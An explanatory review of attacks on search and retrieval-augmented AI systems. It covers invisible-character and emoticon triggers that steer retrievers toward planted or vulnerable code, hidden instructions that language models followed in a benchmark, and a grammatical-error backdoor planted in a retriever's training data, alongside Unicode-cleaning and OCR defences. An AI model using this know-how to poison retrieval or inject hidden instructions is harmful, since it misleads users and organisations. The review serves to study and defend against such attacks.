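Altering the planted snippet raises its score by 0.10, but it stays in last place because its competitors keep their high scores. Altering the query raises the planted snippet's score by only 0.04 but moves it up to second, because the invisible characters make the query less similar to the text it used to match, which lowers the competitors' scores. When the same character appears in both the query and the planted snippet, the competitors' scores fall and the planted snippet's score rises sharply.

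The similarities that Stambolic and colleagues plotted for Python Alpaca follow this pattern. Altering the query raised the planted snippet's similarity to about that of the correct answer, while altering the snippet never raised it that far, though it often moved the snippet up the list, sometimes into the top ten.

The size of the gap depends on the attack. *RAG-Pull* used a short search, with 32 candidates and at most three rounds, and the researchers expect a longer one to improve the results for documents. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a 2026 study of malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents, added a short, specially constructed fragment of visible text to a document and left the query unchanged. The retriever found the document nearly 100% of the time across eight embedding models. The invisible characters in *RAG-Pull* were usually too weak to promote a document unless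 the query was changed too.

An altered query affects only one search, so the attacker has to alter the next query too, whereas an altered document stays in the collection for anyone to find. However, *RAG-Pull* fits the document to a particular query, which the attacker has to guess in advance.

### Safe and vulnerable versions of the same code

The planted snippets in the main experiment had little to do with most of the requests. Stambolic and colleagues also tested pairs of Java snippets that did the same job and differed only in small details, but one was safe and the other had a vulnerability. For about 80% of the unaltered queries, the safe version's embedding was more similar to the query's.

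Adding invisible characters equal to 5% of the query's length, often just two or three, made the vulnerable version more similar to the query in most cases. At 20%, the retriever preferred the vulnerable version for about 80% of queries, an almost exact reversal of its original preference. This suggests that the search steered the queries. The two embeddings start close together, so almost any disturbance could change their order for some queries, but random disturbance would be more likely to produce an even split than a reversal. The study doesn't report a comparison with randomly placed characters, which would have settled the question.

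Stambolic and colleagues describe this as breaking the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to match a request with safe code. The test compares only two similarities, so it doesn't show how often the vulnerable version would outrank the rest of a large collection. This case is still more worrying than the generic snippet, because the vulnerable version does what the user asked. When a language model wrote code from the results of altered queries, a vulnerability scanner found 97.96% more high-severity problems than with ordinary retrieval.

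### From retrieved code to generated code

A planted snippet does harm only if the language model uses it. Stambolic and colleagues passed the retrieved snippets to Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral, and checked its output for distinctive parts of the planted code. The success rates below are the share of queries for which the retriever found the planted snippet and the model reproduced it.

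The attack's success rate on Java with an altered query fell from 62.76% when the retriever returned one snippet to 3.35% when it returned three. The retriever found the planted snippet 99.58% of the time in both cases, so the entire drop came from the language model. The model had nothing else to work from when it received only the planted snippet, but when it received three snippets, it could use code that fitted the request and nearly always left the planted one out.

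Altering both sides made the attack more durable without removing this effect. Success for Java fell from 83.68% with one snippet to 26.36% with three and 8.79% with five. For Python Alpaca it fell from 98.44% to 51.17% and then 48.83%. (The introduction to *RAG-Pull* gives a maximum of 99.44%, but the highest figure in the results is 98.44%, so this is probably a misprint.)

The model's instructions favoured the attacker because they described the retrieved code as coming from a trusted source and required the model to rely on it rather than on its own knowledge. For Java and Python Alpaca, they also required the model to include every snippet, which it evidently did not do in most of the Java cases with three snippets. More cautious instructions might lower the success rates further, especially when the retriever returns only one snippet.

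Automatic scanners did not reliably catch the planted code in the output. The Java scanner missed it even when the model had copied it word for word, and the Python scanner rated it as low severity.

The attack requires an embedding model that preserves invisible characters. The Salesforce model does, but many retrievers have tokenizers that drop these characters or turn them into "unknown" tokens, and removing them before the text reaches the model is an effective defence, according to Stambolic and colleagues. They also write that the attack transfers naturally to other embedding models, but they tested only one, and their limitations section calls for tests on more. The small collections are another reason for caution, because a real code repository would contain many more good answers for the planted snippet to beat. These figures come from the first version of the study, and the team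 has since released a revision with a new subtitle, *Turning Retrieval into a Code-Injection Channel via Invisible Unicode Perturbations* (2026).

### Emoticons as a shared mark

In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses emoticons. A filter for invisible characters would not stop it, because emoticons consist of ordinary visible characters. The researchers chose emoticons because volunteers had found them less conspicuous than coloured emoji or garbled text.

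The attacker adds a few false or misleading texts to the collection and puts the same emoticon in each. When a query contains that emoticon, the retriever returns the planted texts, even if they are unrelated to the query. The attacker can therefore use one set of texts for many queries.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale than *RAG-Pull*. Their three collections held about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, 8.8 million from the web and 3.3 million code records. They planted five texts in each and had the retriever return five results. They put four copies of an emoticon at the start and four at the end of every query and planted text, except when testing the number or position of emoticons.

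They measured retrieval with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of retrieved texts that were planted) and recall (the share of planted texts that were retrieved). With five planted texts and five results, precision and recall are equal, so an F1 score of 0.96 means that 4.8 of the five results were planted on average. The three smaller retrievers, with 110 to 124 million parameters, scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The four larger ones, with more than 7 billion parameters, scored 1.00 on every collection. Without the emoticon in the query, every retriever scored 0.00, so ordinary users would not see the planted texts.

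Fewer emoticons also worked. With Contriever, one of the smaller retrievers, a single emoticon at the start was enough for a score above 0.92 on every collection. Emoticons at random positions had less effect, and emoticons only at the end had almost none. About 83% of the 96 emoticons tested gave scores close to 1. The more complex ones usually did best, and Zhou and colleagues proposed a rough way to predict this from the number of tokens T in an emoticon and the number of different tokens U:

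score = 2TU / (T + U)

An emoticon with three different tokens scores 3, while one with eight tokens, six of them different, scores about 6.9. Common emoji were much less effective, probably because the models already had them in their vocabularies.

The team also reports attack success rates of at least 99.9% for the final answers in its main tests, but these are harder to interpret than the retrieval scores because it is unclear what counts as a success. The team defines success as a manipulated response, although it told the model that judged longer answers to check only whether a response agrees with the correct one. By that test, "I do not know" would count as a success. But one of the defences brought the rate to exactly 0%, which by the same test would mean that the system answered thousands of questions without a mistake.

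### What gives an emoticon its influence

Zhou and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that emoticons are rare tokens in training data, so their embeddings lie far from those of common words and can pull a whole query's embedding away from the query's meaning. When the researchers plotted the query embeddings, ordinary queries were scattered, while queries with the emoticon formed a tight cluster. The emoticon also worsened retrieval on four standard test collections, much as invisible characters lowered every competitor's score in *RAG-Pull*.

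Another of their experiments complicates this account. They paired seven emoticons in all 21 possible combinations, putting one in the query and the other in the planted texts, and the scores were essentially zero. The team argues that rare tokens lie close to one another as well as far from common words. If that were the main cause, different emoticons should have matched at least some of the time. The result fits better with matching on the exact token sequence, with the emoticon working much like a very rare word under BM25.

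Their explanation for the effect of position is that an emoticon at the start shifts every later word. In some models, the input for a word w at position i is the sum of two embeddings:

E_final(w, i) = E_token(w) + E_pos(i)

Inserting m tokens at the start changes the position embedding of every word that follows from E_pos(i) to E_pos(i + m). Inserting them at the end doesn't change the position embeddings of the earlier words. This applies to BERT and similar models, but the four large retrievers are based on Mistral and Qwen models, which represent the distances between tokens instead of adding an embedding for each position. Shifting the whole query leaves those distances unchanged, so this explanation works least well for the retrievers with the highest scores. It also doesn't explain why the query should move towards a text with the same emoticon but not towards one with a different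 emoticon of the same length.

The last explanation is that larger models have embeddings with more dimensions, so a small change can spread across more of them. The evidence that size matters is weak. The difference is between about 4.8 and 5 planted texts out of five, and the large retrievers differ from the small ones in design and training as well as size. SPECTER, for example, was trained on citations between scientific papers. A fairer test would compare small and large versions of the same model, using a single emoticon so that the scores are not already close to the maximum.

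### Defences against the emoticon attack

Zhou and colleagues first tried dilution, retrieving more texts so that the planted ones make up a smaller share, but this did not reduce attack success much. They argue that the emoticon moves the query so far from its meaning that the extra texts are seldom relevant either. In *RAG-Pull*, by contrast, two additional snippets made the Java attack fail almost every time. That attacker had planted only one snippet, while the emoticon attack supplies five texts.

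Two more elaborate retrieval systems, RobustRAG and Self-RAG, also gave limited protection. RobustRAG answers from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, and Self-RAG has the language model assess the texts it receives. The planted texts still dominated the results, but attack success fell to between 75.51% and 91.28%.

Another test used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A threshold low enough to catch most planted texts also flagged many clean ones. The details are unclear because Zhou and colleagues say they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer that doesn't assign the probabilities the calculation needs. They must have used a language model as well.

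Paraphrasing worked best. A language model rewrote each query five times, and the system answered all five versions and combined the answers. Retrieval of the planted texts and attack success both fell to zero on the two general collections. The rewrites removed the emoticon, so the planted texts no longer matched the queries. The drawback is that every question requires five rewrites and five searches. A single rewrite that removed the emoticon should break the match just as well, but the study doesn't report that test.

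The team also trained a BERT classifier to recognise texts containing emoticons, using about 1,500 different ones. It was right 99.22% of the time on a test set of about 7,000 texts. If it wrongly flagged the 2.7 million Wikipedia passages at the same 0.78% error rate, it would raise about 21,000 false alarms while looking for five planted texts. It would also flag many harmless social media posts, because it detects emoticons rather than bad intentions.

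### Who can put the same mark on both sides

Both attacks are strongest when the same unusual mark appears in the query and the planted document. This is the surfacing effect from the search-engine experiments, but on an exact-match engine the match depends entirely on the altered word, while in a dense retriever a meaningless mark can outweigh the rest of the query.

The hard part is getting the mark into someone else's query. *MIRAGE* (2025), which studies attacks that don't change the query, calls this requirement "rarely feasible in realistic, open-domain settings". An attacker could run a prompt website, as in *RAG-Pull*, but would also have to get a snippet into the collection that the victim's assistant searches, and the victim would have to paste the altered prompt into that assistant.

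Zhou and colleagues suggest that users might supply the emoticon themselves, for example by copying text from social media. An attacker could then plant texts with popular emoticons. The results in *EmoRAG* suggest this is unlikely to work often, because the user would have to choose exactly the same emoticon and put it near the start of the question. People usually put emoticons at the end of a sentence, as in the paper's own example query.

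Shared prompts are a more promising route for an attacker. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues argue in *AIP* (2025) that attackers often can't change what users type, but many people reuse publicly shared instructions that hardly anyone checks. An attacker who hid a mark in a popular template would reach everyone who used it. If the system embeds the template together with the user's question, a mark at the start of the template would also be where emoticons had the most effect.

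In some systems, the attacker can legitimately write the query. Zhou and colleagues describe tools that retrieve similar examples to check submitted code for security problems or score submitted documents, so the submission itself is the query. A person who had already planted favourable examples could put the same emoticon in a code comment before submitting the code. Nobody else has to copy anything, and the victim is the organisation that relies on the result. Of the scenarios in the two studies, this one depends least on chance, although neither team tested it on a working assessment tool.

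An attacker who can only publish code may not need a hidden mark. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), the attacker has no contact with the query and plants ordinary-looking but vulnerable code, with comments that describe it as safe. Removing unusual characters would not stop this attack, because it doesn't use any.

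## Cleaning text before it is indexed

Most of the encoding attacks described so far work because a system treats two encodings of the same visible word as different words. A search engine can prevent this by converting both documents and queries to the same standard form, with the documents converted before it builds its index. If it cleaned only the documents, people who pasted the campaigner's altered drug name would find nothing, while cleaning only the queries would leave altered pages hidden. When both are cleaned, the campaigner's pages have to compete with all the other pages about the drug.

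### Finding suspicious characters

The word "dog" can be disguised in several ways. One version uses full-width letters, which are wide forms of the Latin alphabet that Unicode provides for East Asian typesetting. A second replaces the Latin o with a Cyrillic о. A third has a zero-width space after the d. A fourth stores the letters as "god" after a bidirectional control that makes them display as "dog".

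The easiest check is a pattern match, which scans the text for a list of code points. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher and colleagues suggested listing invisible characters, bidirectional controls, deletion characters and selected homoglyphs. Such a list catches the zero-width space and the bidirectional control. The Cyrillic о is harder to catch because it is suspicious only among Latin letters, and a pattern that flagged it everywhere would also flag ordinary Russian text. Full-width letters get through unless the list includes them.

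A pattern match leaves the text unchanged, so the engine still needs a rule for handling it. The engine could show the warning that Boucher and colleagues recommended, either in a message or by highlighting the characters in the search box. Operators could add this without rebuilding an index, and it would help someone who had just pasted the altered drug name. It would not help someone who types the ordinary name and never learns that a page is missing, or someone using an AI assistant that searches in the background. Persian speakers would also see the warning often, since ordinary Persian words contain one of the listed characters.

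### Repairing the text

*Bad Characters* proposes a different repair for each class of perturbation. Boucher and colleagues suggest deleting a standard set of invisible characters, or adding them to the tokenizer's vocabulary if an application needs them. For deletions, the software can carry out the backspace. For reorderings, it can apply Unicode's rules for displaying mixed-direction text and store the letters in the order they appear on screen.

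These repairs have to run in the right order. If software deletes all control characters first, the reordered "dog" becomes a plain "god", with no sign in the text that the letters were ever in the other order.

NFKC, a form of Unicode normalisation that search software often uses, replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of another character, such as ligatures, superscripts and full-width letters, so a full-width "dog" becomes an ordinary one. It doesn't remove zero-width spaces or bidirectional controls. It also doesn't replace Cyrillic letters such as о with the Latin letters they resemble, because Unicode defines them as separate letters.

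The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, indirectly confirms that NFKC does not turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones. It puts characters that cannot occur in NFKC text in a restricted class, but recommends the letters of scripts in everyday use, including Cyrillic. If NFKC converted Cyrillic letters, they would be in the restricted class.

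The same standard defines a way to find look-alikes. Software computes a "skeleton" for each string, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The Unicode Consortium describes a procedure that comes down to these steps:

1. Put the characters in the order in which the screen displays them.
2. Split accented letters into a base letter and a separate accent, a form called NFD.
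3. Delete characters that normally display nothing.
4. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes.
5. Apply NFD again.

This procedure repairs the Cyrillic look-alike, the zero-width space and the reordering. It is less dependable for full-width letters, because NFD does not change them and step 4 changes only the characters on the consortium's list. Running NFKC first converts them to ordinary letters.

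The look-alike list, confusables.txt, has about 6,565 mappings, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One of the 31 characters is the old long s (ſ), which NFKC turns into s and the look-alike list turns into f. An engine that processed documents with one and queries with the other would lose matches on these characters.

Skeletons are meant for comparing short identifiers such as account names, and they merge too many different words for general search. The digit 1 becomes a lower-case l, for example, so "A1" and "Al" have the same skeleton. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English "cop". Step 1 also puts ordinary Hebrew and Arabic into display order, so a skeleton passed to a stemmer or neural model would have those words backwards.

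An engine can avoid some of these mistakes by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. A mixed-script check looks up the script of each character, ignores characters that many scripts share, and flags a word if its remaining characters have no script in common. It flags a Latin "dog" with a Cyrillic о but does not flag the all-Cyrillic "сор". It misses disguises written in a single script, such as the consortium's example of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. The consortium describes another test for such words but warns that it is likely to flag many legitimate words in both alphabets.

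The remaining method ignores code points. It draws the text as an image and then reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR). The table shows what each method does to the four versions of "dog" when used alone.

| Method | Full-width letters | Cyrillic о | Zero-width space | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | Misses them unless listed | Flags it if listed | Flags it | Flags it |
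| Deleting invisible and control characters | No change | No change | dog | god |
| NFKC | dog | No change | No change | No change |
| Skeleton | dog, if the list covers every letter | dog | dog | dog |
| Mixed-script check | Misses them | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rendering and OCR | Probably dog | Usually dog | dog | dog |

### Reading the picture instead of the code

OCR is attractive because it needs no list of bad characters and works with existing models. Boucher and colleagues tested it on an English-to-French translation model that they had already attacked, with 500 altered sentences for each technique. They executed the control characters in Python, drew each sentence in the Unifont font, and read the image with an OCR program that they had tuned to that font. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs.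 The Python step probably contributed to the perfect score for deletions, because it can erase the unwanted letters before the sentence is drawn.

Running unaltered sentences through OCR lowered BLEU, a score for translation quality, by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread them. The experiment didn't measure search, where the damage would depend on which words the program misread. In an exact-match index, a misread drug name won't match a query for that drug, even if the error is a single letter that a translation could survive.

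Two years later, some of the same researchers defeated the defence in *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023). They used combining marks, characters that add an accent to the letter before them. The accents are visible but leave the text readable. An evolutionary search chose which marks to add and where. With at most five marks per text, the accuracy of a toxic-comment classifier behind an OCR step fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two marks were enough to push it below 50%. The chrF score of a translation model that reads images directly, without OCR, fell from 57.9 to 24.5.

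Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text, which they say fully removes the weakness. Their deletion rule covers one block of 112 code points, which includes every mark they used in the attack. But they count 256 combining marks in Unicode, so an attacker could try the others. If NFKC runs first, it joins an e and a separate acute accent into the single character é, which the deletion rule doesn't match, so the software has to split accented letters before it deletes the marks.

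Deleting accents also makes some different words identical. In French, "pêche" (fishing, or a peach) and "péché" (a sin) both become "peche". Where accents matter, *When Vision Fails* suggests training the vision model on altered examples instead, though the model may then learn to read text that people can't.

The OCR program can also be a weak point. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor that makes an OCR model add invisible characters to its output when a small patch appears in the image. An attacker who controls only the text would struggle to draw such a patch, but a system that reads scanned pages accepts whole images from strangers, and these could contain it. Deleting invisible characters after OCR as well as before it would remove the ones the backdoor adds.

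Drawing every page is also awkward, because the operator has to choose a font and an image size and split long texts into pieces that fit without breaking a word. Boucher and colleagues point out that these choices affect how well the model reads. For a collection of millions of pages, rules for particular code points take much less computation, so OCR makes more sense as a second check on pages those rules have flagged.

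A language model could also repair disguised words from their context. The paraphrasing defence in *EmoRAG* does something close to this, since the rewritten queries no longer contained the emoticon. For zero-width spaces, a short deletion rule is reliable and takes much less computation. A language model might be more useful for look-alike characters that no list covers, but it could mistake a rare drug name for an error and change it to another word.

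### Normalisation in a test of AI assistants

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how cleaning affects a complete retrieval-augmented system. Its benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, which use five ways of hiding text. The text is placed in spans that the browser doesn't display, outside the visible area of the page, in alt text (which describes images), in ARIA labels (which describe parts of the page to screen readers), or hidden with zero-width characters. Each page with a hidden instruction has a harmless counterpart.

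Unlike the attacks in earlier sections, this one uses hidden text that contains an instruction to the language model. The attack success rate is the share of queries for which the model followed that instruction, so a high rate doesn't mean that the hidden text raised the page's rank. Guo and Wei ran the benchmark with BM25 and several dense retrievers, and with language models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They told the models not to follow instructions in retrieved text.

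One study compared HTML sanitising, which removes hidden page elements and risky attributes, with Unicode normalisation, which applied NFKC and removed control characters. It also tested adding a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage.

| Hiding method | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
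| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Normalisation cut compliance with instructions that used zero-width characters from 23.2% to 7.8% and had almost no effect elsewhere. Sanitising left the zero-width rate at 23.0%, because an HTML cleaner processes tags and attributes, while zero-width characters are part of the text. Neither step replaces the other, so a system that indexes web pages needs both.

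Removing control characters explains the zero-width result, since NFKC keeps the zero-width space. Neither part of the normalisation changes a Cyrillic letter, although Guo and Wei describe it as a remedy for homoglyphs too, and the main results have no separate row for homoglyphs. The guidance they cite, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*, has not been maintained since 2014. The consortium now refers readers to newer documents, including the standard that defines skeletons.

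On clean pages, sanitising and normalising together lowered MRR@10 from 0.462 to 0.450 and nDCG@10 from 0.598 to 0.589. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Guo and Wei don't report the ranking loss for normalisation alone, which may well be smaller, because sanitising removes whole passages. Normalisation added 5 milliseconds to a typical query of about a second, or just under 0.5%, while sanitising added 31 milliseconds.

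They also planted varying numbers of pages to distort the ranking. The distortion grew with the number of planted pages, and the two cleaning steps together reduced it for both kinds of retriever. However, the published results don't separate the planted pages by hiding method, and the attacker never alters a query, so the results can't show how far normalisation would weaken an attack like *RAG-Pull*, which puts the same invisible character in the query and the document.

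In a harder test, Guo and Wei used 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, and compared their original instructions with an adaptive set. The adaptive set raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence, from 19.1% to 22.2% with normalisation alone, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences. The defences ranked in the same order for both sets. But Guo and Wei describe the adaptive attacks as paraphrases, which would make them a test of new wording. An attacker adapting to the cleaning step would look for characters that it keeps, such as Cyrillic letters.

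Among the attacks that got past the defences, 31% used zero-width characters or homoglyphs inside code. Normalisation was the most effective single step against this group, with a 66% reduction, but it can miss characters where the pipeline preserves code exactly as written. Changing one character can break a program, so there is good reason to preserve code. But code is also where a coding assistant most needs the cleaning, because the attackers in *RAG-Pull* hid their characters in comments, quoted text and variable names.

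### Text that needs these characters

Stambolic and colleagues recommend deleting invisible characters as a defence, but they did not measure its effect. They also point out the drawback that many of these characters have legitimate uses. Joiners, for example, combine several emoji into one.

In some languages, removing zero-width characters can change a word's meaning or make it look wrong. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. One Malayalam word is wrong if the non-joiner is missing. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner, and the word looks unacceptable to readers without it.

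One option is to keep joiners and non-joiners only where they have a function. The Unicode Consortium lists the contexts in which an identifier may contain them. A non-joiner can separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in some Persian words. It has no function between the letters of an English word, so software can delete it there. These rules cover only letters in identifiers, so emoji need a separate rule. An attacker can also still exploit some of the sequences they allow. Tamil needs a joining character in only one special case, and most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same without the character.

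Stambolic and colleagues mention two alternatives to deleting invisible characters. Developers could train the embedding model to handle them, or choose a tokenizer that turns them into "unknown" tokens. The second option may not be enough when the attacker controls both the query and the planted snippet, because two texts full of "unknown" tokens still share an unusual feature.

A more general answer to the objection is to keep two copies of each page. The engine indexes the cleaned copy and displays the original, so Persian readers still see every word spelled correctly. The Unicode Consortium likewise says that skeletons are not for display. It also says that software must recompute them when it moves to a new version of Unicode, so an engine that stored them would have to rebuild that part of its index.

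Keeping an original copy alongside the cleaned one protects the page, but cleaning can still add wrong matches to the results. A Persian speaker who searches for "a letter" also gets pages that contain "names of", and someone who searches for 2⁵ gets pages about 25, because NFKC turns the superscript into an ordinary digit. This is a small loss for most searches, and a later ranking step can use the original spelling to sort the matches. But if the engine boosts exact matches with the original, the drug campaigner regains some of the advantage, because the altered name exactly matches the pasted query. Limiting that boost to characters in contexts where they have a legitimate function would be safer.

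Cleaning right-to-left text requires less of a compromise because most directional characters in Hebrew and Arabic pages affect only the display. The engine can drop them from the indexed copy without changing any words. Only the characters that override the normal order need the full reordering step.

In an AI assistant, the language model also receives the retrieved text. If the system searches the cleaned copy but passes the original to the model, any hidden instruction in the original still reaches the model. The system should therefore pass the cleaned copy to the model, although the model's answer may then misspell a Persian word that the original page spelled correctly.

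## Grammatical errors planted in a retriever's training data

Normalisation doesn't remove grammatical errors. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) used such errors to plant a backdoor in a dense retriever. They altered its training data so that ungrammatical questions would match ungrammatical passages, even when the two had nothing else in common.

The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation*, and its latest version is titled *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*. The new title reflects the main difference from the emoticon attack, in which the attacker has to get an emoticon into someone else's query, whereas people make grammatical mistakes unintentionally.

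### From the training data to a user's mistake

Before the retriever is trained, the attacker adds grammatical errors to both the question and the passage in some of the training pairs. In the paper's example, the question becomes "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" and the matching passage describes the film as "an 1976 American science fiction action films". Researchers call this a clean-label attack because each passage still answers its question. Someone checking the pairs would find careless writing but no wrong matches.

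Someone else then trains a retriever on this data and uses it to search a collection. The attacker adds passages, such as spam or hate speech, to that collection and puts grammatical errors in them too.

The user triggers the attack by making grammatical errors in a query. For example, "How tall is the actor who plays Hagrid in Harry Potter?" retrieves a passage about the right actor, but if the user writes "actors" for "actor" and "during" for "in", the retriever returns an advertisement for a fringed skirt.

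The attacker doesn't need to see the retriever's weights or know how its owner trained it, so the attack is easier than methods that calculate each planted passage from the model. However, the attacker must be able to alter both the training data and the collection.

### Errors from student essays

Long and colleagues wanted errors that people really make, so they took them from NUCLE, a collection of essays by students at the National University of Singapore. Annotators have corrected 27 types of mistakes in its about 59,800 sentences.

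The team reversed these corrections. If the annotators changed "a" to "the", for example, the program would sometimes change a correct "the" to "a". It could also delete "the" or replace it with "an". The more often a correction occurred in the essays, the more likely the program was to make the opposite change. After the team dropped the rarest replacements, 1,037 remained. The team limited the number of mistakes per sentence with an error rate of 10%, or about one mistake in a ten-word question.

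### How a shared error becomes a reason to match

Dense retrievers usually learn from a contrastive loss, a number that is low when a question scores higher with its own passage than with other passages. For a question q, its passage p and a set of wrong passages k₁, k₂ and so on, called negatives, the loss is

L = −log { exp(s(q, p)/τ) / [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, kᵢ)/τ) ] }

Here s is the similarity score and τ is the temperature, a constant the team set to 1. (The formula printed in the paper leaves p out of the denominator, but the standard loss includes it.) The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right passage, and training changes the embeddings to bring it closer to 1.

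A simplified score shows why the errors matter. Suppose that it has two parts:

s(q, d) = t(q, d) + w · e(q) · e(d)

The first part, t, measures how well the topics match. In the second, e is 1 for an ungrammatical text and 0 for a grammatical one, so the bonus w is added only if both texts contain errors. The table gives the loss for an ungrammatical question whose own passage also contains errors and has a topic score of 3. Each row has one negative, and the numbers are invented.

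| Negative passage | Topic score | Loss with w = 0 | Loss with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar topic, no errors | 2 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| Similar topic, with errors | 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Different topic, no errors | −3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

When the negative is grammatically correct and on a similar topic, the bonus cuts the loss by more than half, because it raises only the right passage's score. If the negative also has errors, both scores rise equally and the loss doesn't change. If the negative is on an unrelated topic, the topic score already rules it out, so there is little loss left to remove.

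The same result follows from differentiating the loss with respect to w. For an ungrammatical question whose own passage has errors,

∂L/∂w = −P_clean

where P_clean is the total probability that the model currently assigns to error-free passages. Training therefore raises w fastest when error-free wrong passages look like plausible answers. For a correctly written question, e(q) is 0, so the bonus disappears and the retriever behaves normally.

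A real retriever has no separate setting for w, but it can get a similar effect by moving the embeddings of ungrammatical texts closer together. Long and colleagues believe this happens.

### Success rates on five question sets

The main experiments used DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), a retriever built on BERT. The collection was the English Wikipedia of December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Long and colleagues altered 20% of the training pairs and planted 10,000 ungrammatical passages, or 0.048% of the collection.

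They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top results. The table gives the attack success rate for the top five results, along with accuracy, the share of questions for which the top five included a passage containing the answer. All the figures are for the backdoored retriever.

| Question set | Success, clean questions | Success, ungrammatical questions | Accuracy, clean questions | Accuracy, ungrammatical questions |
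|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1.46% | 52.22% | 34.06% | 22.98% |
| TriviaQA | 0.79% | 41.89% | 71.09% | 57.61% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 18.92% | 67.37% | 47.89% |
| WebQuestions | 0.30% | 12.50% | 59.74% | 47.64% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.43% | 8.79% | 68.88% | 56.77% |

By chance, at least one planted passage would be in the top five for about 0.24% of questions, and the rates for clean questions are close to that. The backdoored retriever's accuracy on clean questions was also within about a percentage point of an untampered DPR's on every set, so an operator who tested it with well-written questions would have little reason to suspect tampering.

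Long and colleagues don't explain why the rates for ungrammatical questions differ so much. The rates rise with the size of the training set, from about 1,100 questions for CuratedTREC to 70,100 for SQuAD, so having more altered pairs may raise them. But Natural Questions and TriviaQA have nearly the same number of training questions and very different rates. Question length may also matter, since longer questions have room for more errors.

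A success means that one planted passage out of 10,000 reached the top five, possibly in fifth place below four good answers. The attacker doesn't choose which passage it is. The experiments also test only retrieval. In *RAG-Pull*, the language model usually ignored an irrelevant snippet when it had better ones. An assistant might ignore a skirt advertisement in the same way, but a person reading search results would still see it.

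In the main test, the team planted Wikipedia passages with errors added. To check that the attack also works with other material, they planted 100 ungrammatical film reviews in a reduced collection of 210,000 passages and searched it with WebQuestions. A review reached the top five for 9.10% of ungrammatical questions, compared with 6.59% when they planted 100 Wikipedia passages instead. The planted text therefore doesn't need to resemble the rest of the collection. The 6.59% is about half the rate in the full collection, even though planted passages made up the same share of both collections, which suggests that the absolute number of planted passages also matters.

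### The choice of negatives

A retriever's owner chooses which negatives to train with, and this choice had a large effect. DPR usually trains on batches of 128 questions with two kinds of negatives. In-batch negatives are the passages paired with the other 127 questions, and about 25 of them contain planted errors when 20% of the pairs are altered. Hard negatives are passages that BM25 ranks highly for a question but that don't contain the answer. They come from the original collection, so they have no planted errors.

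Long and colleagues trained retrievers on WebQuestions with different training mixtures. In two of the tests, they removed every altered passage from the negatives. In practice, a retriever's owner couldn't do this without knowing which passages the attacker had altered, but it helps isolate the cause.

| In-batch + hard negatives | Success, clean questions | Success, ungrammatical questions | Accuracy, clean questions |
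|---|---|---|---|
| 127 + 0 | 0.10% | 3.45% | 51.13% |
| 127 + 0, altered passages removed | 1.03% | 8.42% | 46.41% |
| 63 + 64 | 0.25% | 10.33% | 60.93% |
| 127 + 128 | 0.30% | 12.50% | 59.74% |
| 63 + 64, altered passages removed | 7.19% | 50.10% | 57.97% |
| 0 + 128 | 14.47% | 59.94% | 60.24% |

Hard negatives alone gave the attacker the highest success rate, 59.94%. The paper attributes this to hard negatives not pushing ungrammatical texts apart during training, as ungrammatical in-batch negatives do. Removing the altered passages from the 63 + 64 mixture raised the rate from 10.33% to 50.10%, which supports this explanation.

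The same change had much less effect without hard negatives, raising the rate only from 3.45% to 8.42%, so error-free negatives are not enough by themselves. The simplified score suggests that this is because most in-batch negatives are about unrelated topics, and the model can reject them without using the errors. Hard negatives resemble the right passage, so an error shared by the query and the right passage helps the model tell the two passages apart.

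Hard negatives also make the attack easier to notice. When the team used only hard negatives, planted passages appeared for 14.47% of clean questions, probably because training never included ungrammatical passages as wrong answers to correct questions, so the model didn't learn to keep them apart. The usual mixture of negatives hides the backdoor better, but an attacker who only supplies data can't choose which negatives are used. The model's owner has a good reason to include hard negatives, since training without them lowered accuracy on clean questions by more than eight percentage points.

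### Untampered retrievers and ungrammatical questions

The main results compare the backdoored DPR on clean and ungrammatical questions. Long and colleagues tested the untampered DPR only on clean questions, so they did not directly measure how often it would return planted passages when a question contains a grammatical error.

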